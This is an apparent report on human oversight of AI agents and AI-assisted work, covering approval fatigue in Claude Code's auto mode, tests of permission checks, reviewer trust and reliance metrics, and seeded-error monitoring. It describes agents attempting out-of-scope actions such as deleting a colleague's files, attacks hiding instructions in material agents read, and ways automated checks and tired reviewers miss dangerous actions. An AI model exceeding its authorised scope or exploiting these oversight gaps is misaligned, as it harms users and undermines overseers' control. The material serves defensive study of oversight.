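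Reviewers also have a lot to read, since Anthropic's agents now work far more hours than its employees do. Hochstein gives estimates by department from the workforce study by Wilmers and colleagues, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent 40 hours reading would get through less than a tenth of it. Much of this output presumably doesn't need reading, but somebody has to decide which parts do. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Employees have also built, among other tools, an agent that sorts other agents' requests.

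*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that adding approval gates can make a team less safe if reviewers run out of attention. Anthropic's detection rates can be used for a rough example. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, three of them dangerous. If the user has to review all 300 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones, they will stop 0.15 dangerous actions on average. Now suppose a filter sends the user only ten actions, including two of the three dangerous ones. A fresh user who catches 17% of those two will stop 0.34 on average, more than twice as many. Almost nine in ten dangerous actions would still get through, so the remaining prompts also have to be easier to judge.

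According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### What automated checks miss

Auto mode did well on commands that looked dangerous, but independent tests have found that it did much worse when the danger lay in something not visible to the check.

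Human reviewers can catch actions that automated checks miss because the user did not write down everything they meant. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent also tries to delete a colleague's files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this limit. On requests like this, the three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far and blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate ones. Using a stronger model did not reliably help.

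Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checks missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked 2% to 3% of legitimate ones. With the limits stated, the agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. However, the researchers wrote those sentences from the answer key, and a busy user would probably leave something out. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier stress test of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous requests and also found that most out-of-scope actions got through.

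The check may also fail to detect what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files that, in a project with different settings, deletes the source code and its history. They built 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no check and 62.7% with auto mode. They used another company's model in place of the one that normally does the checking, so the result is better evidence about judging commands by their text than about Anthropic's product.

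Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives a second model a short report of what changed. The second model then keeps or undoes the changes. Harm fell to 7.8% of tasks, and Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Caper can't undo an action that reaches the outside world, such as a payment, so the tests ran with the network switched off.

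Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. After a test by the AI safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic improved the check, and the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts on the newest Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the success rate was 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks.

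For Claude Code's automated check, the share missed depends heavily on what it has to recognise:

| What the check had to recognise | Source | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly dangerous command | Anthropic | 11% |
| A synthetic attack inserted into recorded coding work, after improvements | Apollo Research for Anthropic | 7% |
| An action outside limits that the user had not stated | Yang and colleagues | 42–67% |
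| The same action with the limits stated | Yang and colleagues | 8% |

The third row is a range because Yang and colleagues ran the check three times on the same 24 actions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The figures are rough because there were so few actions, but they suggest that a deployer can gain more by stating the limits of a task than by waiting for a better model to do the checking.

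### Alternatives to approving every action

A team can start by keeping gates only where they are worth their cost. A gate on one type of action is worthwhile if

*p* × *c* × *H* > *t*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, *H* is the cost of the harm and *t* is the cost of the review. Suppose a developer's time costs $120 an hour. For a routine command with *p* = 1/2,000, *c* = 5% and *H* = $5,000, review is worth 12.5 cents, or about four seconds. For a change to a live customer database with *p* = 1/200, *c* = 50% and *H* = $200,000, it is worth $500, or more than four hours. The formula hides one complication. Each extra gate uses up attention and so lowers *c* at all the others.

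A software team might sort its gates like this:

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Harm if wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Nothing to undo | Low | None |
| Edit code on a separate copy | Yes | Low | One review of the finished change |
| Install outside software | Partly | Medium | Automated check in a sealed workspace |
| Delete live customer data | Often not | High | A named person approves the exact command after seeing what it will delete |

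Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing the file to a stranger is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted, refer to one exact action, show its combined effect with earlier actions, and make claims that the user can check.

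Reviewing a plan before work starts requires one decision instead of dozens, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans properly. The rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another design. Agents also don't always follow their plans. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers rely on the plan to predict what the agent will do, which is risky if nobody checks the agent's work against the plan afterwards. Anthropic's experiment would be easy to repeat with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, and testing whether users notice it would be more useful than measuring how often they reject plans.

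Where mistakes are reversible, people can review finished work in batches or check a random sample. A batch shows related changes together, which makes them easier to judge than a series of separate commands. But review after the fact can come too late. Wu and colleagues tested a system that let commands run and then showed the agent its own changes so that it could undo them. On one set of tasks, this left slightly more harm than having no check, partly because undoing a change can't take back a leaked password.

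Another option is to let software handle ordinary cases and send the exceptions to people. Auto mode does a version of this by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the idea with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

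| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 54% |
| The person set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 10.9 | 40% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who still approved nearly half of them. Seeing fewer prompts evidently did not make people more careful, although an 11-minute session may be too short for fatigue to matter. The prompts described each action without recommending a decision. People would probably scrutinize an action more if the prompt explained why the software had stopped it, but Yan did not test this.

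Rules set in advance did worst because most people avoided making any. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The sentences that worked well for Yang and colleagues were narrower, specifying whose files the agent could delete and in which project. A user can probably state the limits of a single task more easily than a standing policy on spending money.

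People in Yan's study caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. Over a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of place, and each prompt explained in plain language what would happen. We would expect this difference if reviewers miss problems because the problems are rare and the prompts are unreadable, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation.

Finally, a team can limit what the agent can access. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in August 2026 that he agreed auto mode is better than constant approvals but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubted that any such check could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like a normal part of testing, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. If an agent can't access the customer database, no check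 is needed there. The drawback is that someone has to configure access for each new capability.

### When to keep individual approval

Anthropic responds to approval fatigue by taking people out of routine decisions. Mitchell and colleagues instead want to make people better at those decisions, through breaks, rotation and regular practice. They reject the argument that better-aligned models will make human oversight obsolete, which they say depends on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. They also doubt that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because people using agents have to approve actions rather than evaluate search results.

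The two sides overlap more than this suggests, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement. The test results support dividing the work this way. Software can examine the 400th command as closely as the first, and a person knows things the request left out, such as which files belong to a colleague.

Approving actions individually is useful when a deployment is new, because nobody yet knows which limits the team has forgotten to write down, and each refusal can reveal one. If a developer stops the agent from deleting a colleague's files, the team can add that limit to its standing instructions instead of relying on someone to notice next time. The team should record the reason for every refusal and set a date to review which actions need approval, before people start approving them out of habit.

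Early approvals are less useful as evidence that the AI deserves more independence when reviewers miss many errors. If a reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, finding none in a hundred cases is compatible with an error rate as high as about 22%, rather than the usual 3%. A team that wants to raise the AI's autonomy tier needs to check at least some of those cases more closely.

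Individual approval also makes sense for rare changes that could do serious damage, because a reviewer who gets only a few such requests a week has time to read them. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions on important production systems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval. Rewarding reviewers for the number of changes shipped would undermine both measures.

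Even a well-designed approval step needs testing, because real dangerous requests may be too rare to show whether the reviewer would catch one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors for reviewers to find, and giving those who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn the results into a performance score. Reviewers might then learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

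## Measuring trust and reliance over time

To tell whether people rely on an AI as much as they should, a team needs to know what the person did with the AI's output in each case and whether that output was right. Software usually records what the person did, but few teams record whether the output was right.

### What well-calibrated trust looks like

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it.

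Trust can be right on average and still wrong in almost every case, so Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the invented scan team's AI is right about 95% of ordinary scans but only 60% of scans taken after brain surgery, which make up a tenth of the total, so that it is right 91.5% of the time overall. A clinician who gives every scan a 92% chance of being sorted correctly is almost perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts the AI far too much on post-surgery scans and slightly too little on the rest.

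The last property of trust is specificity. Trust with high functional specificity varies between the AI's functions, so a clinician might trust the AI to find a bleed but not to measure it. Trust with high temporal specificity changes as the AI's performance changes, so it would fall if accuracy dropped in the week after a new scanner arrived.

### How trust changes with experience

Most studies measure trust once, at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried to predict it after every success and failure. Their model keeps two running scores, *α* for good experiences and *β* for bad ones, and treats trust as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that gets narrower as experience accumulates. The predicted level of trust is the mean of that curve:

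trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

A success adds *w*ₛ to *α*, and a failure adds *w*_f to *β*. The starting values represent the person's first impression.

A clinician who starts at *α* = 6 and *β* = 4 has a trust level of 0.60. If a failure counts three times as much as a success (*w*ₛ = 1, *w*_f = 3), ten successes raise trust to 16/20, or 0.80, and a failure then cuts it to 16/23, or 0.70. An early failure does much more damage than a late one. After 100 successes, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.96 to 0.94.

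If the AI is right with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

For this clinician and an AI that is right 95% of the time, trust ends up at 0.86. The formula gives exactly 0.95 only if failures and successes count equally, so a person who gives failures more weight will end up trusting a good AI somewhat too little, however long they work with it.

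That assumes the person notices every failure. If the clinician notices only one failure in five and counts the rest as successes, the AI seems to be right 99% of the time and trust settles at 0.97, above the AI's true reliability. So people can come to trust the AI more because they rarely check it.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while the drones' imperfect detectors alerted them to possible threats. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models, although the researchers had removed some of the older models' usual inputs for the comparison. Failures changed most participants' trust more than successes did. But some participants' trust swung widely (the paper calls them oscillators), and a few disbelievers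 reported very low trust throughout.

The model also assumes that the AI's reliability never changes, so it is a poor guide to trust after an update. Suppose our clinician has seen the AI handle 1,000 cases at 95% reliability, which then drops to 80%. After another 100 cases, the model's estimate of trust has fallen only from 0.86 to 0.83, though it should be heading for 0.57. Nobody knows whether real people adjust that slowly, since the participants worked with the drones for about an hour. People also hear about failures from colleagues. *TIP* (2023) extends the model to include such reports, but assumes that people give them truthfully.

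### Two teams with the same acceptance rate

Reliance is easier to observe than trust. A team can express over-reliance and under-reliance as shares:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each team accepts 970.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
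| Wrong outputs rejected | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 of 950 | 30 of 950 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 3.2% |

Team A stops most of the errors. Team B would do better to stop reviewing, because it catches no errors and rejects 30 good outputs. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate could not tell the teams apart.

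Researchers have been slow to agree on measures like these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, after excluding those that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. The 22 studies still varied in their definitions and metrics, and 20 of them tested novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced staff. Most used a sequential design, in which a person typically answers before seeing the AI's advice and can then revise. A deployer can use this design on a sample of cases to see whether a clinician who accepted a correct output would have given the same answer alone.

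The formulas also require every output to be either right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's answer can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. If an AI writes a report with 40 factual claims, two of them false, and the reader corrects one before sending it out, the reader has neither accepted nor rejected the report. The team can count claims instead of reports, which gives an over-reliance of one in two, because the reader accepted one of the two false claims. Counting claims doesn't help with advice on strategy or tone, which may have no correct answer.

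### Telling skill from caution

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or just by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects and *F* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well the reviewer tells right from wrong, and the criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting anything:

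*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who rejects at random has a *d*′ of 0.

These two invented reviewers have the same sensitivity:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 50 | 42 (84%) | 25 (50%) |
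| Right outputs rejected, of 950 | 151 (16%) | 22 (2.3%) |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 2 | 2 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | 1 |

The strict reviewer catches 17 more errors but rejects 129 more good outputs. The added strictness is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about seven and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is probably true in a hospital but may not be in a marketing department. The right amount of caution also depends on how good the AI is. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

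What a manager should do next depends on this distinction. A lenient reviewer may need more time or a clearer idea of the consequences of missing an error, whereas a reviewer with low sensitivity may be unable to see the problem at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the ability to detect relevant cues as a precondition of successful monitoring. If the screen doesn't show which files a command will delete, telling the reviewer to be stricter will lead them to reject more commands, whether harmful or not. Ordinary performance figures can miss changes in strictness. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two ways of presenting AI advice can lead to the same accuracy and the same agreement with the AI while changing how much evidence people require. It found that expertise did not protect against this shift.

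These measures are unstable when counts are small. Team A rejected no correct outputs, so its sensitivity calculation includes *z*(0), which is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection to score how well job candidates check AI work, and includes a correction for zero counts. A common correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. With it, Team A's sensitivity is about 3.5 and Team B's is about −0.5, which is no better than rejecting outputs at random.

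### Finding out which outputs were wrong

A team can learn the truth about past outputs in three main ways, and each leaves something out.

Some errors are discovered only later, as when a patient whose scan the AI rated routine comes back with a bleed. Such outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they can take months to appear, and they are often missing for cases where people rejected the AI's output. If a bank's reviewer overrules the AI and refuses a loan, nobody will find out whether the customer would have repaid it. The bank can count the bad loans its reviewer approved, but it can't calculate over-reliance or under-reliance, because both depend on how many of the rejected outputs were right.

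A faster method is a second reading, in which another person judges a random sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The estimate is rough, though, because errors among accepted outputs are rare. Suppose a second reader checks all 30 of Team A's rejections and 97 of its 970 acceptances, and finds two errors among the acceptances. Scaling up gives 20 accepted errors and an over-reliance of 40%, which is the true figure. But two errors in 97 is also compatible with a total of 2 to 70 accepted errors, and so with an over-reliance of about 7% to 70%. The second reader may also miss the errors that the first one missed, which makes the team look better than it is.

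Seeded errors avoid both problems because the team knows the right answer in advance and decides how many to plant. The scan team could take old scans with confirmed bleeds that the AI had wrongly rated routine, and add eight a week to the usual 400 on the routine list. Using the AI's own past mistakes is better than inventing new ones, since a clinician who catches obvious errors may still miss the kind the AI makes. Someone has to track the seeded scans and remove each one as soon as the clinician has decided, so that it never delays a patient or ends up in a medical record.

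If a team tests reviewers only with planted errors, a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. The team also needs to check some rejections of real outputs, or plant correct outputs alongside the wrong ones.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airport security has been seeding errors for decades. X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of real bags, typically 1% to 4% of bags. When officers suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the officer has to inspect the bag again without the projection, in case it also contains a real weapon.

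In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, seen by 728 officers at one European airport over four years, to find out how many are needed to assess one person fairly. They measured statistical reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. In the first half-year, it took 93 projections per officer to reach 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for the individual, the usual advice is at least 0.8, which took 159 projections, and ideally above 0.9, which took 357.

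A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described this relationship well. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k* *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

so going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many projections. By the last half-year the airport would have needed 728 per officer to reach 0.9, and no officer had seen that many. Detection rates had risen so high that officers' scores hardly differed. Officers may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two, and they recommend replacing easy images when the average approaches 90%.

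Officers' scores on projected threats do predict how well they detect real ones. Airport staff sometimes send people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and officers who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% better odds of finding them. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones, so an officer's score probably overstates how many real threats they would catch.

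Part of the reason may be that planted threats can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when threats were projected onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto bags (8%). If officers learn to look for the flaws, the test trains them in a skill that doesn't help them catch smugglers. A human-AI team faces the same risk if its planted test cases have an odd date format or always arrive on Monday mornings.

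Seeding also changes the rate it measures, because people are worse at finding rare things. Eight planted bleeds a week would raise the number on the scan team's routine list from four to twelve and probably make clinicians more alert. This helps while the seeding continues, but the team shouldn't expect the measured rate to hold after it stops.

### How much twenty seeds can show

Suppose the clinicians catch 16 of the first 20 seeded bleeds. The obvious estimate is 80%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of seeds and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

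[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Seeds caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

A team that catches 58% of errors would miss more than two in five, while one that catches 92% would miss fewer than one in twelve. Twenty seeded errors are enough to show that clinicians are reading the scans, but not enough to rank the clinicians. Two clinicians who each catch 70% in the long run will still differ by four or more out of 20 in over a fifth of comparisons.

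### Spotting a change quickly

A team that already knows its usual rate may mainly want to learn when it gets worse. Waiting for monthly totals is slow, and a bad fortnight can disappear into a good month. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every seed. In its simplest form, the team keeps a score *S* that never drops below zero:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ)

where *x*ₙ is +2 if the reviewer missed the latest seed and −1 if the reviewer caught it. When the score reaches 8, somebody investigates.

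At the usual miss rate of 20%, the score tends to fall, by 0.4 points per seed on average, so it stays close to zero. If the miss rate rises above a third, the score tends to rise. Suppose the next ten seeds are caught, missed, caught, caught, missed, missed, caught, missed, missed, missed. Starting from zero, the score goes 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 4, 3, 5, 7, 9, and the chart raises an alarm at the tenth seed.

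The threshold determines how often the team gets false alarms. With these numbers and a steady 20% miss rate, a false alarm occurs about once every 250 seeds, or roughly every seven months for the scan team. If the miss rate jumps to 40%, the alarm comes after about 23 seeds on average, or three weeks. If it jumps to 50%, the alarm comes after about 14 seeds. Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 would make false alarms less than half as frequent but delay real alarms.

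An alarm shows that the miss rate has probably changed, but not why. The clinicians may be tired, the list may have grown, or the newest batch of seeds may be harder than the last. The team should first check whether the seeds are harder, since that is the easiest explanation to test.

### Do experienced users monitor their agents?

The largest published study of how reliance on an AI agent changes with experience had no record of which outputs were wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed use of Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among users with 750 sessions it was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. The share of turns they interrupted rose from 5% among people with around ten sessions to about 9%. (A turn is one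 stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It takes the higher interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". The Decoder viewed the same numbers more skeptically, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

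The interruption rate could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, while a user on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose people always interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If sessions are equally long, moving from 20% to 40% of sessions on automatic approval would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. The 1% and 21% rates are invented, but comparing the real ones for new and experienced users within each mode would test Anthropic's interpretation directly.

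Interruptions are also a weaker measure of trust because people interrupt for different reasons. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users already had enough help in 7% of cases, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and had changed the requirements in 5%. The first two groups, about half of all interruptions, may have been responses to something the agent was doing wrong, but the first also includes cases in which the user just had more to add.

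Experienced users may also differ from new ones in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The data covers people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged at least about five a day. Most beginners never become such heavy users, and those who do may have supervised differently from the start.

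A falling intervention count can also mislead. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correcting, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a decline in oversight.

The study makes it less likely that experienced users generally start the agent and walk away, since they would then hardly interrupt more than beginners do. Some of them are clearly watching, at least some of the time. But the study can't show whether they interrupt the right 9% of turns, and two groups of users with the same interruption rate could differ as much as Team A and Team B. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives a reason to doubt that they do. It reports that agents move fast and act across many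 systems at once, so a small mistake can spread quickly. Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 testers included known errors, but it tested approval prompts. Nobody seems to have run the obvious next experiment, which would be to plant a dangerous action in a session on automatic approval and time how long the user takes to stop it.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Asking staff how much they trust the AI is a poor substitute for watching what they do, though many organisations would find it easier. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people's trust in automation did not predict whether they noticed its failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire about complacency toward automation. People who scored as highly complacent detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability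 was constant, compared with 18.7% for the others. A manager who retrained staff because they scored as highly complacent would have picked the people who were better at detecting those failures.

Self-assessments of skill have a similar weakness. According to Peh and colleagues, a review of 16 AI literacy scales found that only three tested performance, while the rest measured what people believe about their own ability.

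Some researchers have tried to infer trust from eye movements, brain activity or sweat on the skin, which avoids interrupting people to ask. Guo and Yang consider the sensors intrusive and sensitive to noise. Hospitals would probably also struggle to persuade radiologists to wear them.

Questionnaires are still useful for explaining behaviour that the team has already measured. Suppose the night shift's over-reliance rate is 70%. If the staff say they trust the AI completely, they may not know where it fails. If they say they distrust it but have only 40 seconds per scan, showing them more of its mistakes won't help, because they already expect mistakes. The logs would be identical in both cases. A short conversation may reveal more than a 1-to-7 scale, provided staff believe that an honest answer won't be used against them.

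### When measurement becomes surveillance

All the measures above require a detailed record of what each person decided, how long they took and how often they were wrong. Staff have good reason to worry about who will see it. The National Academies committee wants organisations to track operators' misuse and disuse of AI, and airports already act on such data. Under EU rules, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain, and at many airports they can't resume screening until they pass a test. Buser and colleagues note that some airports also reward or penalise officers based on their scores.

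Penalties can ruin the measurement as well as the working atmosphere. A reviewer whose pay depends on catching seeds can score higher by rejecting anything slightly unusual, which changes the criterion but not sensitivity. Colleagues can also warn each other when they spot a seed. Penalties would often be unfair too, because each person sees so few seeds. If eight clinicians share eight seeds a week, each sees about one. Reaching the 93 events that gave the airport even a first indication would take nearly two years, and by then the clinician, the AI and the list would all have changed.

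For most teams, this suggests measuring the group. The scan team can learn in a few weeks whether its check still works without scoring individuals. Anthropic's study took a similar approach when it dropped any category of use that too few customers shared. A hospital could likewise refuse to report on any group smaller than, say, five people.

A group average can hide a serious problem. If seven clinicians catch 90% of seeded bleeds and the eighth catches 10%, the team averages 80%, but one patient in eight gets almost no check. Where a miss can kill someone, it seems justified to measure individuals to some extent, as it is for airport officers. The team would then need to plant many more errors per person, and match each with a planted correct output so that nobody could score well by rejecting everything.

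Before seeding the first error, the deployer should agree with its staff what it will record, who can see the records, when it will delete them, and whether they can affect anyone's pay or job. Staff should know that errors will be seeded, but not when. It would also help to let staff report the AI's mistakes, for example through the repository the National Academies committee suggests, where users and supervisors record erroneous or unexpected behaviour by the AI. People may mind being tested on the AI's mistakes less if they can also report them and see someone act on the reports.

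## Training, feedback and practice without the AI

Once the scan team knows that its clinicians accept too many of the AI's mistakes, the department has to change how they work. A reminder to be careful is easy to give, but its effect fades quickly. Coaching, a different order of work and regular practice without the AI all take staff time, so a department needs to know what benefits to expect.

### Coaching in the Nairobi clinics

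Penda Health runs the clinics in Nairobi where an AI checked clinicians' notes in the background. Penda randomly gave this tool, AI Consult, to half of the clinicians at each clinic from late January to mid-April 2025 (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The tool read each part of a patient's record as soon as the clinician finished it. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could ignore. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning, but they did not have to change anything. The tool ran silently for the other clinicians, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received.

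The warnings made little difference at first. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who never saw the warnings. Penda's reviewers judged the warnings to be generally good, so in March the company began an active campaign:

- A respected colleague at each clinic explained what the tool did well and badly, and coached people individually.
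- Training sessions went through real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning.
- Each clinician received their own rate of unresolved warnings and saw how it compared with their colleagues' rates. Many were surprised.
- Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

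| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The coaching may not explain the difference between the columns. Penda also made the tool much faster during the first month and adjusted when it gave warnings, and clinicians had more experience with it by March. No group kept the tool without the coaching, so these effects can't be separated. Chance may also have played a part, since a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that a gap as large as the one for treatment would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The fall in unresolved warnings is more convincing because it was large and did not happen in the comparison group.

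Feedback also did not work for some of the clinicians who needed it most. By the end, the best tenth of clinicians left no red warnings unresolved, but the worst tenth's rate of unresolved warnings was rising again. Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had generally disengaged.

Penda's measure has the same weakness as an acceptance rate, since it counts every unresolved warning as a failure. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended in green. They found no such error in more than half of the red cases. For test orders, the colour did not predict errors. A clinician who wanted a better score could follow every warning, including the wrong ones. A deployer that copies the scheme should have someone judge a sample of the rejected warnings and give clinicians credit for the ones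 they were right to reject.

The clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end, with no similar fall in the comparison group. Clinicians may have become better at medicine, or better at writing notes that avoided warnings. Penda could have distinguished between these explanations by switching the tool to silent mode for a few weeks and having physicians observe some visits directly.

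### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Penda's clinicians made their own decision before the AI commented on it. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, recommend the same order for trainee surgeons. The trainee forms a plan, then compares it with the AI's plan and explains what the AI added and where it might be wrong. Their article is an editorial and reports no test of the method.

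An earlier experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), gives the idea some support. It involved 199 people and tested three ways of making them think before accepting an AI's answer. They had to decide first, wait for the answer, or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a deployer should expect complaints and shortcuts.

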